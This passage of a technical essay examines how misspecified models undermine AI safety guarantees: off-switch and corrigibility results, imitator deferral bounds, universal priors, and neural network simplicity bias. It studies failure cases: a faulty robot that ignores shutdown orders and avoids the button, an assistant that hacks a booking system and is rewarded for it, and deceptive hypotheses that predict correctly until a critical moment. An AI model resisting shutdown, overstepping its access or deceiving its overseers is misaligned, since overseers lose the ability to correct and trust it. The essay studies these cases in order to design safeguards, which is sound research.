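Milli and colleagues simulated robots with the wrong features, using ten actions per round. These robots used the weights that best fit the orders so far, instead of a full posterior. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and it could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. When it had extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than necessary at first but still reached the best possible performance. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

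A sensible order can look like a mistake to a robot whose model is missing a feature. Suppose the robot scores three coffees on strength and temperature as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights on these two features make the middle coffee better than both others. If someone orders it because it is the only decaf, the robot serves a different one, even if this is the first order it has received.

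If the simulated robots assumed the wrong value for the human's reliability, $\beta$, they would still act the same way, because the error rescales the best-fitting weights without changing which action looks best. A Bayesian robot might act differently, because $\beta$ determines how much the human's orders count relative to its prior.

As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders and check, for each one, whether weights fitted to that order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. If too many orders failed the check, the robot obeyed from then on. When features were missing, this robot earned more reward than a robot without the check, and when none were missing, the two did equally well.

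In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that missing features can leave a robot "confidently wrong." He would let a robot weigh orders against its own judgment only when its designers think they have identified the relevant features. A self-driving car might qualify, since a distracted passenger who suddenly has to take over may drive worse than the car. Otherwise, he would have the robot obey for a long initial period. He added that a robot able to learn about missing features needs a much larger set of possible reward functions, so people have to give it more information before it becomes useful.

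### A sign error and a shutdown button

Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot can be uncertain about preferences and still ignore an order to shut down. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's game, a preference $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot believes the risky option is worth $2 + 52\theta$.

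A robot with the error expects the risky option to be worth 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about $\theta$, but it prefers the risky option in both cases, so no order changes its choice, not even an order to shut down, which it values at 0. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50. These cases lower the human's expected value by 2.5, while the other 95% raise it by at most 1.9. The game therefore has a negative expected value for the human, whatever orders the human gives.

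Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders raises the value to 0.9. The human always orders the safe option first, which a working robot takes for a reward of 1. A faulty robot tries to take the risky option, and the human then shuts it down for a reward of 0. But a faulty robot will avoid situations where the button works if it can, and the expected loss then returns. Rewarding the robot for shutting down isn't reliable either. If the reward is large, a working robot also shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward only replaces what the robot would otherwise expect, a faulty robot still avoids the button whenever doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

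The check proposed by Milli and colleagues doesn't catch every error of this kind. Carey describes a robot whose code treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, and the robot passes the check because its predictions match every order under that representation. But it takes the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders forever.

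Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the reward function, the prior or the set of actions is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, a problem the paper leaves unsolved. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach. It keeps safety objectives separate from the task reward and ranks them above it, so no expected gain on the task can outweigh them.

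*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is desirable or a defect. The mathematical results on each side are compatible, because the theorem on disobedience assumes a correct posterior and Carey's faulty robots don't have one. The two sides disagree about which case to design for. Carey has the better argument on shutdown, because the button exists for cases where the robot's model is wrong, and people press it mainly when they think something has already gone wrong. A robot that disobeys only when its model is right would still be useful for tasks like ordering coffee.

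A forum post, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examines other assumptions behind the off-switch result. If the game lasts 100 rounds, for example, a robot that is told to shut down after proposing an action may infer only that this action is bad, and stay on to propose another. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem. The post notes that its disobedient robots mostly paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the rejected plan. Carey's faulty robot, however, does carry out the plan. A commenter on the post argued that the main problem is misspecification, not human irrationality. A robot can correct for a person's errors as long as its model of them is exactly right.

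### Biased feedback

*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) applied these concerns to systems that learn a reward function from human ratings. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another guest's name with the user's. The user sees only a confirmed reservation and gives a thumbs-up.

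Suppose a Bayesian learner assumes that users know how it got the table. It expects a thumbs-up 90% of the time from a user who doesn't mind the hacking and 10% of the time from one who does. Each thumbs-up raises the odds that the user doesn't mind by a factor of 9, so three raise them by a factor of 729. Even if the learner considers every possible attitude toward hacking, it can become confident in the wrong one because its model of how attitudes produce ratings is wrong.

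Dragan also describes bad features that never appear in training. A robot that has never encountered lava has no evidence about whether people want it to drive through lava. Other features, such as persuasion, are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. If the training examples contain only a little persuasion, the learned reward may favor as much of it as possible.

For errors of this kind, she proposes keeping a full distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. The robot's reward functions would assign different values to lava, which gives it a reason to ask. She concedes that this doesn't help if the feedback is systematically biased. Uncertainty protects the robot against gaps in the data, but biased ratings make it confident in the wrong reward function.

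### Is an imitator as safe as its best approximation?

Cohen and colleagues' conjecture that an imitator is about as safe as its best approximation of the demonstrator can fail without further conditions. Suppose a driver overtakes at half of all opportunities, and the imitator has two models of the driver with equal priors. One gives a 0.42 probability of overtaking and the other 0.6, so the 0.42 model is the better approximation. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the imitator asks the driver 18% of the time until one of the models drops out. A random-walk calculation shows that the 0.42 model drops out first in about 37% of runs. In those runs, the imitator then overtakes 60% of the time and never asks again.

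Let the bad event be 550 or more overtakes in opportunities 10,001 through 11,000. Its probability is below 0.1% for the driver and far lower for the 0.42 model, but about 37% for the imitator.

A smaller $\alpha$ helps less than it would if one of the models were true. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the better model still drops out first in about 2.6% of runs, whereas a true model would drop out with probability at most two in $10^{14}$. The likelihood ratio of the 0.6 model to the 0.42 model is a supermartingale only when raised to a power of about 0.11, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches $k$ is at most about $1/k^{0.11}$ instead of $1/k$.

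Adapting the original proof would require a condition that rules out this example. One possibility is the condition from the previous section, that no weighted average of the models is closer to the truth than the best model. If this holds after every history, the probability that the best model ever leaves the top set is at most $\alpha$ divided by its prior weight, the same bound as for the true policy. The condition is demanding because one model has to be the best in every situation. A model that is closest to the driver on highways may be far off in town, and the imitator could settle on that model before ever leaving the highway.

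The bad event would also have to be unlikely when control passes back and forth between the demonstrator and the approximation. Suppose a nurse gives a patient's daily dose in the morning, the best approximation nearly always gives it in the evening, and neither checks the chart. Either alone would almost never give two doses in a day. But if the imitator asks the nurse in the morning and acts for itself in the evening, the patient gets both doses.

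We also need a limit on how often the imitator asks for help, and the proof of the existing limit doesn't work if the true policy is missing from the class.

Even with such a proof, a designer would have to show that the best approximation is safe, because the model with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence can be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

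## Whether a universal model class settles the matter

Most of the failures in the last two sections happened because the true hypothesis was missing from the model class. One defense is to include every environment that a computer program could simulate, with a prior weight of about $2^{-n}$ for a program of $n$ bits, so that simpler environments start out more likely. This is the prior used in Solomonoff induction, and it amounts to predicting the output of a universal computer that is fed random bits. The class then includes environments where the machine wears out after 500 uses or where the accident that nobody listed happens. Cohen and Hutter write that such a class is large enough to make the realizability assumption "innocuous."

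Using a universal model class to defend the realizability assumption works well for prediction but less well for the safety theorems, because the true environment may get an extremely small weight and no computer can run the exact agent.

### A world that contains the agent

A Bayesian agent with this class is uncomputable, because no program can work out its posterior exactly. If the rest of the world depends on the agent's reasoning, the world may also be uncomputable and so fall outside the class. A real agent has to be computable, so it can only approximate the ideal one.

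How much this matters depends on how the agent affects the world. Cohen and Hutter's world-models take the agent's actions as inputs, so they don't have to predict the agent. A chemical plant that responds only to valve commands can be computable even if its controller isn't. The problem arises when something else responds to the agent's reasoning, such as an engineer who reads its memory and acts on its next decision in advance. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be correct.

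An agent much smaller than its environment might still know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, since these could be short to write down. But it might be unable to compute what follows from them. Applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of each observation under each hypothesis. An agent that can't compute these probabilities can't tell how well the true hypothesis fits its observations, even if it has that hypothesis in memory.

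Uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs is called logical uncertainty. An ordinary prior over mathematical statements doesn't solve this problem, because no computable set of probabilities is consistent with everything a sufficiently rich theory implies. Any such computable prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent's beliefs oscillate wildly as it proves more theorems.

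The universal class's prediction guarantee doesn't require a computable world, because the bound on its log loss relative to each hypothesis holds whatever generates the data. But according to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

### Agents that model each other

The difficulty is greater when several such agents interact. Suppose two Bayesian agents each consider every computable policy the other might follow. Each agent's own policy is uncomputable, so neither is in the other's class. Adding both policies to the class can change the best responses so that they fall outside it again, as adding tit-for-tat did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In game theory, the problem of finding a large class that contains its own best responses is called the grain of truth problem.

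Leike and colleagues solved this problem for a very large class with a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about randomized programs, including programs that query the oracle themselves. Each question specifies a program, an input and a probability $p$. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and no if it outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$. Otherwise, it may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither condition applies and the random answer is allowed.

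The class consists of all environments that a program can simulate with this oracle. It includes the Bayesian mixture over the class and an agent that acts optimally under that mixture. To choose between two actions, the agent builds a program that outputs 1 with a probability above one half exactly when the first action has the higher value, and queries the oracle about that program. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomize.

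Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, found that the paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They supply the proof and show that such players eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. If the players don't know the game, the result requires them to use Thompson sampling. They must repeatedly draw a model from the posterior and follow the best policy for that model for a while.

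Wyeth and colleagues also explain why earlier impossibility theorems don't apply. A theorem by Nachbar requires that for every randomizing policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only picks actions to which the randomizing policy gives at least some fixed probability. The oracle's class violates this condition. Foster and Young proved that players can fail to learn when their payoffs include small random perturbations drawn from a continuous range. Exact ties then have probability zero, so players have no reason to randomize in games where they need to. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary perturbations. The reply is correct, but their solution therefore depends on the true payoffs being in the class.

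*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further and has each agent predict its own actions along with its observations, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. With a reflective oracle, the class can contain the true universe even when that universe includes other agents of the same kind, and the agents' predictions then converge to the truth. An agent's own choices also become evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent can expect the copy to cooperate if the agent itself cooperates.

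The earlier safety proofs don't carry over unchanged to an agent that also updates on its own actions. In the precedent theorem, actions are inputs, so the true probabilities cancel regardless of how the agent picks its actions. If the agent updates on its actions, the cancellation also requires the true hypothesis to predict the agent's own policy correctly.

These results show that realizability can be consistent among agents of equal power, which was in doubt before. But nobody could run these agents exactly, because their oracle is only limit-computable. A program can produce answers that converge to the right one, but nobody can tell how close the current answer is. The agents also share the same oracle, while practical systems would use rough approximations of it. The theorems don't guarantee that two agents using such approximations would be in each other's model classes.

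### The cost of a small weight

Suppose the world is in the class and its shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the length of about 125 characters of text. Its weight is then $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. (Random events in the world don't add to this length, since a program can draw random bits as it runs.)

The effect on a guarantee depends on whether its bound grows with $1/w$ or with $\ln(1/w)$, since each extra bit of program length doubles $1/w$ but adds only 0.69 to $\ln(1/w)$. For example, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a logarithmic bound on its agent's safety deferrals. The table compares four quantities at two weights, using the same settings as before where they apply. The imitator has two possible actions, and $\alpha$ is $w/100$, so the true policy leaves the top set with a probability of at most 1%.

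| Quantity | $w = 0.001$ | $w = 2^{-1000}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Extra log loss of the Bayesian mixture | 6.9 | 693 |
| Safety deferrals in Ebtekar and Cohen | 69,000 | 6.9 million |
| Largest $1-\beta$ for a 1% failure probability in Cohen and Hutter | $10^{-7}$ | $9 \times 10^{-306}$ |
| Sum of cubed deferral probabilities in Cohen and colleagues | $5 \times 10^{19}$ | $6 \times 10^{1211}$ |

The first two rows remain meaningful because a system that runs for years could tolerate 6.9 million deferrals. A program of a million bits would raise the limit to about 7 billion. The last two rows are useless in practice because a top set that leaves out only $9 \times 10^{-306}$ of the posterior includes nearly every program that fits the data, and some of those programs will predict disaster from almost any action.

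Cohen and colleagues relate this difference to a general pattern. Errors tend to grow with $\ln(1/w)$ when a learner predicts with the full mixture, and with $1/w$ when it predicts with the single most probable model. Their imitator resembles the second kind of learner because it uses a few leading models individually. It can't switch to the mixture because a single combined forecast doesn't show whether the models behind it disagree.

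### Watching the mentor first

The reply to this problem, as before, is to watch the mentor for an initial period. In a favorable case, half of the remaining weight is on models that confidently predict one action, and half is on models that confidently predict another. Each observation then nearly doubles the weight of the true model. A weight of $2^{-1000}$ would approach one half after about a thousand such observations.

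In many problems, the weight on the exact truth stays tiny even after the agent has learned to predict well. Suppose a coin's bias takes 1,000 binary digits to write, and the class gives equal weight to all $2^{1000}$ biases of that length. A million tosses determine the bias to within about a tenth of a percentage point, or roughly ten binary digits, which raises the weight $w$ on the exact truth to only about $2^{-990}$. The agent's forecasts are then excellent, but any bound that depends on $1/w$ is still astronomically large. The theorems require the weight to be on the exact truth, and the data can't distinguish it from the biases closest to it.

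Watching the mentor also can't distinguish between models that differ only about actions the mentor never takes, such as opening the hot valve. The true model's weight therefore can't rise above its share among the models that agree with it about everything the mentor has shown.

The same problem applies to hypotheses about the distant future. Ebtekar and Cohen note that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's confidence that rewards will never be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. Its confidence about the near future usually grows much faster, so their proofs rely on short horizons.

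I think the reply about watching is right for models that differ in ordinary behavior, but it isn't a general answer to the drawbacks of a universal prior.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, so "simple" has no unique meaning. A program that translates one language into another limits the difference. If the translator takes 500 bits, switching languages can lower a hypothesis's weight $w$ by at most a factor of $2^{500}$. This adds at most 347 to the extra log loss, so predictions get only a little worse. But for a bound that grows with $1/w$, a factor of $2^{500}$ is enormous. Cohen and colleagues say there are no clear criteria for choosing the language.

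A bad choice of prior can also ruin an agent's behavior. Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed dogmatic priors that can keep AIXI following an arbitrary policy forever. Leike and colleagues apply the idea to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and the first wins if the sides match. One player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but would win all of them by always showing heads. The second could win every round by showing the opposite side each time.

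Neither player changes its policy, because each has a prior that makes any departure look disastrous. Realizability holds for both, since the truth is in the model class, and each predicts the results of its own policy more and more accurately. Both still fail, because they never test the false belief and so the data never correct it.

A mentor who departs from the policy can correct such a belief. But the choice of language also affects the safety guarantees for deferring agents, because a model in which the dangerous event leads to very low reward gets a tiny weight if the event is hard to describe in that language. A designer could add a short instruction to the language for a known danger, but not for one that nobody has thought of.

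### Programs that predict well until it matters

A universal class contains programs that match the true program for years and then make one badly wrong prediction. The simplest kind is a copy of the true program with an added switch that triggers the wrong prediction. The switch takes extra bits, so such a program usually has less weight than the true one.

A more worrying kind of program might be shorter than the true model. It could describe a simple world in which an intelligent being evolves, works out what the agent is about to observe, and predicts it correctly in order to gain influence. At a critical moment, the being would give a false prediction that serves its own goals. The program doesn't need to contain the being's knowledge at the start, because the being acquires it as the program runs. I don't know of a proof that such programs have less weight than the true model in a typical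 universal prior.

The bound on log loss limits the damage only loosely. Suppose the true world is deterministic and has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. Each time the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability below one half, its log loss is at least $\ln 2$, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. The bound doesn't restrict when these errors occur, and a single one could be catastrophic.

An agent that asks for help when its plausible models disagree has a better defense. Suppose a deceptive model of a demonstrator has 1,000 times the weight of the true one, and the two have agreed so far. The deceptive model now gives a harmful action probability 1, while the true model gives it 0. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, both models are in the agent's top set, so the lowest probability for every action is 0 and the agent asks. The demonstrator's answer then rules out the deceptive model. This works no matter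 when the two models first disagree, as long as the true model is in the top set. If the deceptive program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, that requires $\alpha$ to be below about $10^{-30}$.

This defense is harder to apply to a learner that searches for one good program and keeps it. Having a correct program in the class doesn't help if the search finds a deceptive one first. One could instead train the learner on many artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior. If the real world is effectively one more draw from that prior, the learner can't distinguish deployment from training, and testing it in $n$ worlds should reduce the chance of failure during a deployment of the same length to roughly $1/n$.

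The main objection is that a competitive system needs real text and data, which reveal the date and much else about its situation. A deceptive program could wait for a sign that its testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. The objection is to the premise that the real world is like another draw from the training prior. The proposal's logic is sound if that premise holds, so realizability is again the weak point. The premise is also stronger than having the truth in the class, since it requires the prior to be a good guide to which worlds the system will encounter.

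### Cutting the class down to fast programs

A designer can make the agent computable by limiting the running time of the programs in the class. Cohen and colleagues suggest programs that run in linear time, or in proportion to the length of the input. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem uses a class with limits on time and memory. The theorem would also hold for the full universal class, which contains the necessary switches for every event that a program can recognize, but the agent would then be incomputable.

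A time limit on world-models restricts which dangers the theorem covers. If a world-model's total running time up to step $t$ can grow only in proportion to $t$, the theorem covers events that a program can recognize in a fixed amount of time at each step. These include "the controller has just opened the valve while the gauge reads hot," but not an event that requires rereading the whole history. If the total time can grow like $t^2$, each check can take time proportional to $t$, which is enough to read the history once. If any polynomial is allowed, the theorem covers every event that a program can recognize in polynomial time.

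Worlds containing similar agents also remain a problem. An agent that consults every linear-time model will generally need more than linear time itself, so a world with a second such agent isn't in the class.

Even a computable agent may be far too slow. An agent that tried programs in order of length would have to run about $2^{1000}$ of them before it reached a 1,000-bit program for the true environment. Ebtekar and Cohen say that a version of their agent restricted to quickly recognizable events would still be very slow. They mention neural networks as a possible way around this, citing evidence that these networks approximate Solomonoff induction.

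Most seriously, the true environment may need more computing time than the limit allows. Suppose the corrosion in a tank depends on turbulence that takes an hour to simulate for each step, and every model in the class has one second per step. The class may still contain very good approximations, and the mixture will predict nearly as well as the best of them. But if all the models leave out the same rare pattern of turbulence, they can all predict that a valve is safe when it isn't, and the agent won't ask for help.

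## Whether overparameterized neural networks make the assumption approximately true

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights determine what each unit computes. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps that each reduce the error on a few examples. A network is overparameterized if it has more weights than training examples.

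Ebtekar and Cohen hope to make their agent practical by using neural networks, which depends on these networks approximating Solomonoff induction. The argument is that large networks can represent almost any function, and that training finds a function that fits the data and tends to be simple. Training would then resemble Bayesian inference under a broad prior, and realizability would hold approximately. There is good evidence for parts of this argument, but it supports only average accuracy on familiar inputs, and the safety proofs need more than that.

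### Representing and fitting almost anything

Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer has enough units. Hornik extended the result to other types of units in 1991. These universal approximation theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that a network of a given size has enough units, that training will find the right weights, or that the right function has a usable prior probability. A prior over continuous weights can give every exact setting probability zero, as a uniform prior over a coin's bias does for every exact value.

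Large networks also fit their training data, but even a perfect fit doesn't show that a network has found the true function or that its outputs will be correct on other inputs. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can perfectly fit images with random labels, even though no rule connects the images to the labels.

### A bias toward simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured which functions a network tends to compute before training. They studied functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 strings of seven bits. Their network, with 10 layers and 40 units per hidden layer, can express all $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) of these functions. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. They estimated each function's complexity $K$ by how well a standard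 type of compression could shorten its list of 128 answers.

The probability of a function with complexity $K$ fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. The number of such functions grows roughly as $2^K$, so each level of complexity gets about the same total probability. A slightly weaker bias toward simple functions would not be enough to maintain this balance. If the probability fell as $2^{-0.8K}$, functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about a million times as likely as those with a complexity of 20.

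Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, explain how such a bias can arise from a uniform choice of weights. Suppose functions are described by 100-bit strings that are read only up to the first "END" marker. If a function's description takes 20 bits including the marker, the other 80 bits can be anything, so a uniformly random string describes that function with a probability of at least $2^{-20}$. In a network, a simple function likewise leaves many weights free, because it doesn't use all the units.

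Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the test. The networks did far better than chance when the target function was simple. Networks with larger initial weights did worse on simple targets, even though they gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. All the networks did poorly on very complex targets.

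A further experiment tested the comparison with Bayesian inference. It combined the measured prior with an estimate of how likely functions of each complexity were to fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that gradient descent found in 1,000 runs with different initial weights and training sets. In this small setting, at least, training behaves much like Bayesian inference with a preference for simplicity.

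However, the match is between groups of functions with the same complexity, and a pessimistic agent's safety can depend on one unlikely hypothesis. A sample of 100 million networks can't measure probabilities far below one in 100 million. The compression method also misses some simple patterns, such as the digits of pi, which a short program can print but ordinary compression can barely shorten. A bias toward compressible answers is therefore not quite a bias toward short programs. On the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mingard and colleagues saw similar patterns but could not calculate the likelihoods. In a preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), they wrote that much more work was needed to tell whether the links to Solomonoff induction were "superficial or profound."

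Another of their experiments used learners that rejected every function above a chosen complexity. When that limit was below the target's complexity, the learners were misspecified and usually couldn't fit the training data, so the problem was easy to notice. A network large enough to fit random labels can fit the training data even when it is misspecified, so its training error wouldn't reveal the problem.

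### When a small network could have produced the labels

Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a typical network that fits the training data will also do well on new data, if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. They call the narrow network the teacher. Their learner draws random weights until it finds a network that makes no training errors. Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that a single random draw computes the same function as the teacher. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's error rate on new examples is below $\varepsilon$ if the number of training examples is more than

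$$\frac{\ln(1/\tilde p) + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The learner needs about $1/\tilde p$ draws to find a copy of the teacher and will have stopped by then, so the proof treats it as choosing from a finite list of about that length. The number of examples needed to choose safely from a list grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which here is about $\ln(1/\tilde p)$. If $\ln(1/\tilde p)$ is 1,000, about 101,000 examples are enough for an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

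This theorem assumes realizability, since the teacher has to get every label right. But it shows that the network's prior can give the teacher much more probability than the number of weights would suggest. For some architectures, $\ln(1/\tilde p)$ depends mainly on the size of the teacher and only weakly on the size of the large network.

It's less clear that such teachers exist for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no network had reached zero test error even on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They also calculate how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the performance of real networks on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labeled photographs. For ResNet18, a standard network with a test error of about 30%, the teacher could have at most about 241,000 weights, roughly a fiftieth as many as ResNet18 has, and would still have to label every image correctly.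 They can't check whether such a teacher exists, because training may fail to find a network that small even if there is one.

If the teacher does exist, the formula implies that $\ln(1/\tilde p)$ is about 384,000, so the teacher's prior weight is about $10^{-167{,}000}$. That is acceptable for learning from a million images, because only the logarithm of the weight matters there, but it is far too small for safety bounds that grow with $1/w$, such as Cohen and Hutter's.

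We can't rely on training to fix this. The theorem shows that most of the networks that fit the data have a low error rate, but not that most of the posterior is on the teacher. Two networks also count as "the same function" if they agree on inputs that occur in the data, so two copies of the teacher can give completely different outputs on an input with probability zero, such as opening a valve that nobody has ever opened.

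This learner also differs from ordinary training. Experiments that draw whole networks at random have used at most a few dozen examples, because the method is slow. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent ever favors the small minority of networks that fit the data but generalize badly.

### Compression bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, proved limits on how badly some of these models can do on new text. If the loss on one document always lies in a range of width $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ satisfies

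$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of independently drawn documents and $P(h)$ is a prior chosen before seeing them. Lotfi and colleagues used a Solomonoff prior, so a model that compresses to fewer bits gets a better bound.

"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" reports bounds for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained under constraints that made it highly compressible. The bound on its loss on new text was 12.12 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15.62 for random guessing. The bound on how often its top choice is wrong was 96.41%, which guarantees that it gets at least 3.59% of tokens right. Its actual loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The same network with ordinary training had a loss of only 4.35,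 but its bound was 70.76, which is worse than random guessing.

Later work improved these bounds by counting tokens instead of documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) obtained meaningful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights and writes good text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Its bound on the loss for new tokens is typically about 1.8 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) above the training loss. If the training loss is about 2, the bound is about 3.8, while random guessing among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8.

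Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, compress a model by recording how to train it again. A student model proposes training samples, and a stronger teacher model picks the ones to learn from. Someone with the same random seed can recreate the proposals, so the record needs only the teacher's choices, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. The record takes about one bit per weight for models whose size suits their training budget. At the same loss, larger models compress to fewer bits than smaller ones. The method gives the best bounds so far for models with billions of weights.

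These results are strong evidence that language models learn regularities instead of only memorizing, but they don't show that the models come close to realizability, and their proofs don't assume it. The Solomonoff prior is a choice made for the calculations, not a measurement of the prior that training follows, and a model can be simple without being true. The bounds also limit only the gap between training loss and loss on new data, while realizability concerns the gap between the model's loss and the loss of the true process. Nobody knows the true process's loss for human text.

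The bounds also cover only certain models and inputs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a bound for a compressed model may not hold for the original. The token-level bounds of Finzi and colleagues average over possible next tokens but keep the preceding text fixed, so they don't cover new contexts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the standard bounds assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's policy affects which data it sees.

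### Errors that a flexible function doesn't remove

Suppose a network predicts the average pressure in a tank, and its noise model is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. But the pressure also jumps by 10 units once in a thousand readings. These jumps raise the average by only 0.01, and the network can predict that average exactly. But it gives a rise of more than 8 units a probability below $10^{-15}$, while the true probability is about 0.1%. A larger network wouldn't help, because the error is in the noise model. Language models don't have this particular problem, because they output a separate probability for every possible next token.

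The input may also lack the variable that causes harm. Suppose the plant's operators always looked for corrosion before opening a valve, but the records contain only gauge readings and valve positions. In the records, opening the valve at a certain reading never caused an accident. Even if a network learns this relationship perfectly, an agent that opens the valve without looking will cause an accident if the tank is corroded. A longer input history helps only if it contains some trace of the corrosion.

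A preference for simple functions can make things worse. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems usually rely on superficial features of the training data. A system that relies on such shortcuts can do well on held-out data and fail once it is in use. For example, if every photograph of a safe valve was taken in daylight, the simplest rule that fits the data may depend on the brightness of the image.

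Computation also limits which functions a network can express. A network of fixed size does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs, so it can't exactly reproduce turbulence that takes an hour to simulate. Other functions can be expressed in principle but almost never appear in practice. In one test, Mingard and colleagues compared two versions of their network that could both express every function. Among 10,000 samples, one version produced no solutions with a complexity above about 70, and the other produced none below about 70.

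### The cold posterior effect

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that such networks often predicted better when they artificially sharpened the posterior. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the data, the sharpened posterior is

$$p_T(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big[\,p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,\big]^{1/T}$$

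with a temperature $T$ below 1. Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$. At $T = 0.1$, odds of 2 to 1 between two hypotheses become 1,024 to 1. This is called the cold posterior effect, and it is surprising because $T = 1$ should be best if the prior and the likelihood are right and the calculation is exact.

Some researchers think the problem lies in the likelihood. Aitchison argued in 2021 that image datasets contain unusually clear labels because their makers discard ambiguous images. Suppose they keep an image only if three people independently choose the same label. If a model assigns probability $p$ to that label, it should assign probability $p^3$ to all three people choosing it, but the usual likelihood uses only $p$. Raising the likelihood to the third power would correct the error.

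Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, is another possible cause. Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that it caused most of the effect in their experiments, but Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect could persist even with a more principled treatment of the copies. Fortuin and colleagues attributed the effect to the usual normal prior over weights, and reduced it with priors that allow more extreme weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reviewed these explanations and concluded that the effect still wasn't completely explained.

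*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that misspecification alone isn't enough to cause the cold posterior effect, because it can make a Bayesian learner follow the data too closely or not closely enough, and the effect appears only in the second case, underfitting. This helps explain why remedies for misspecification can change the learning rate in opposite directions. A cold posterior corresponds to a rate above 1 (though it also sharpens the prior), whereas SafeBayes looks for rates below 1.

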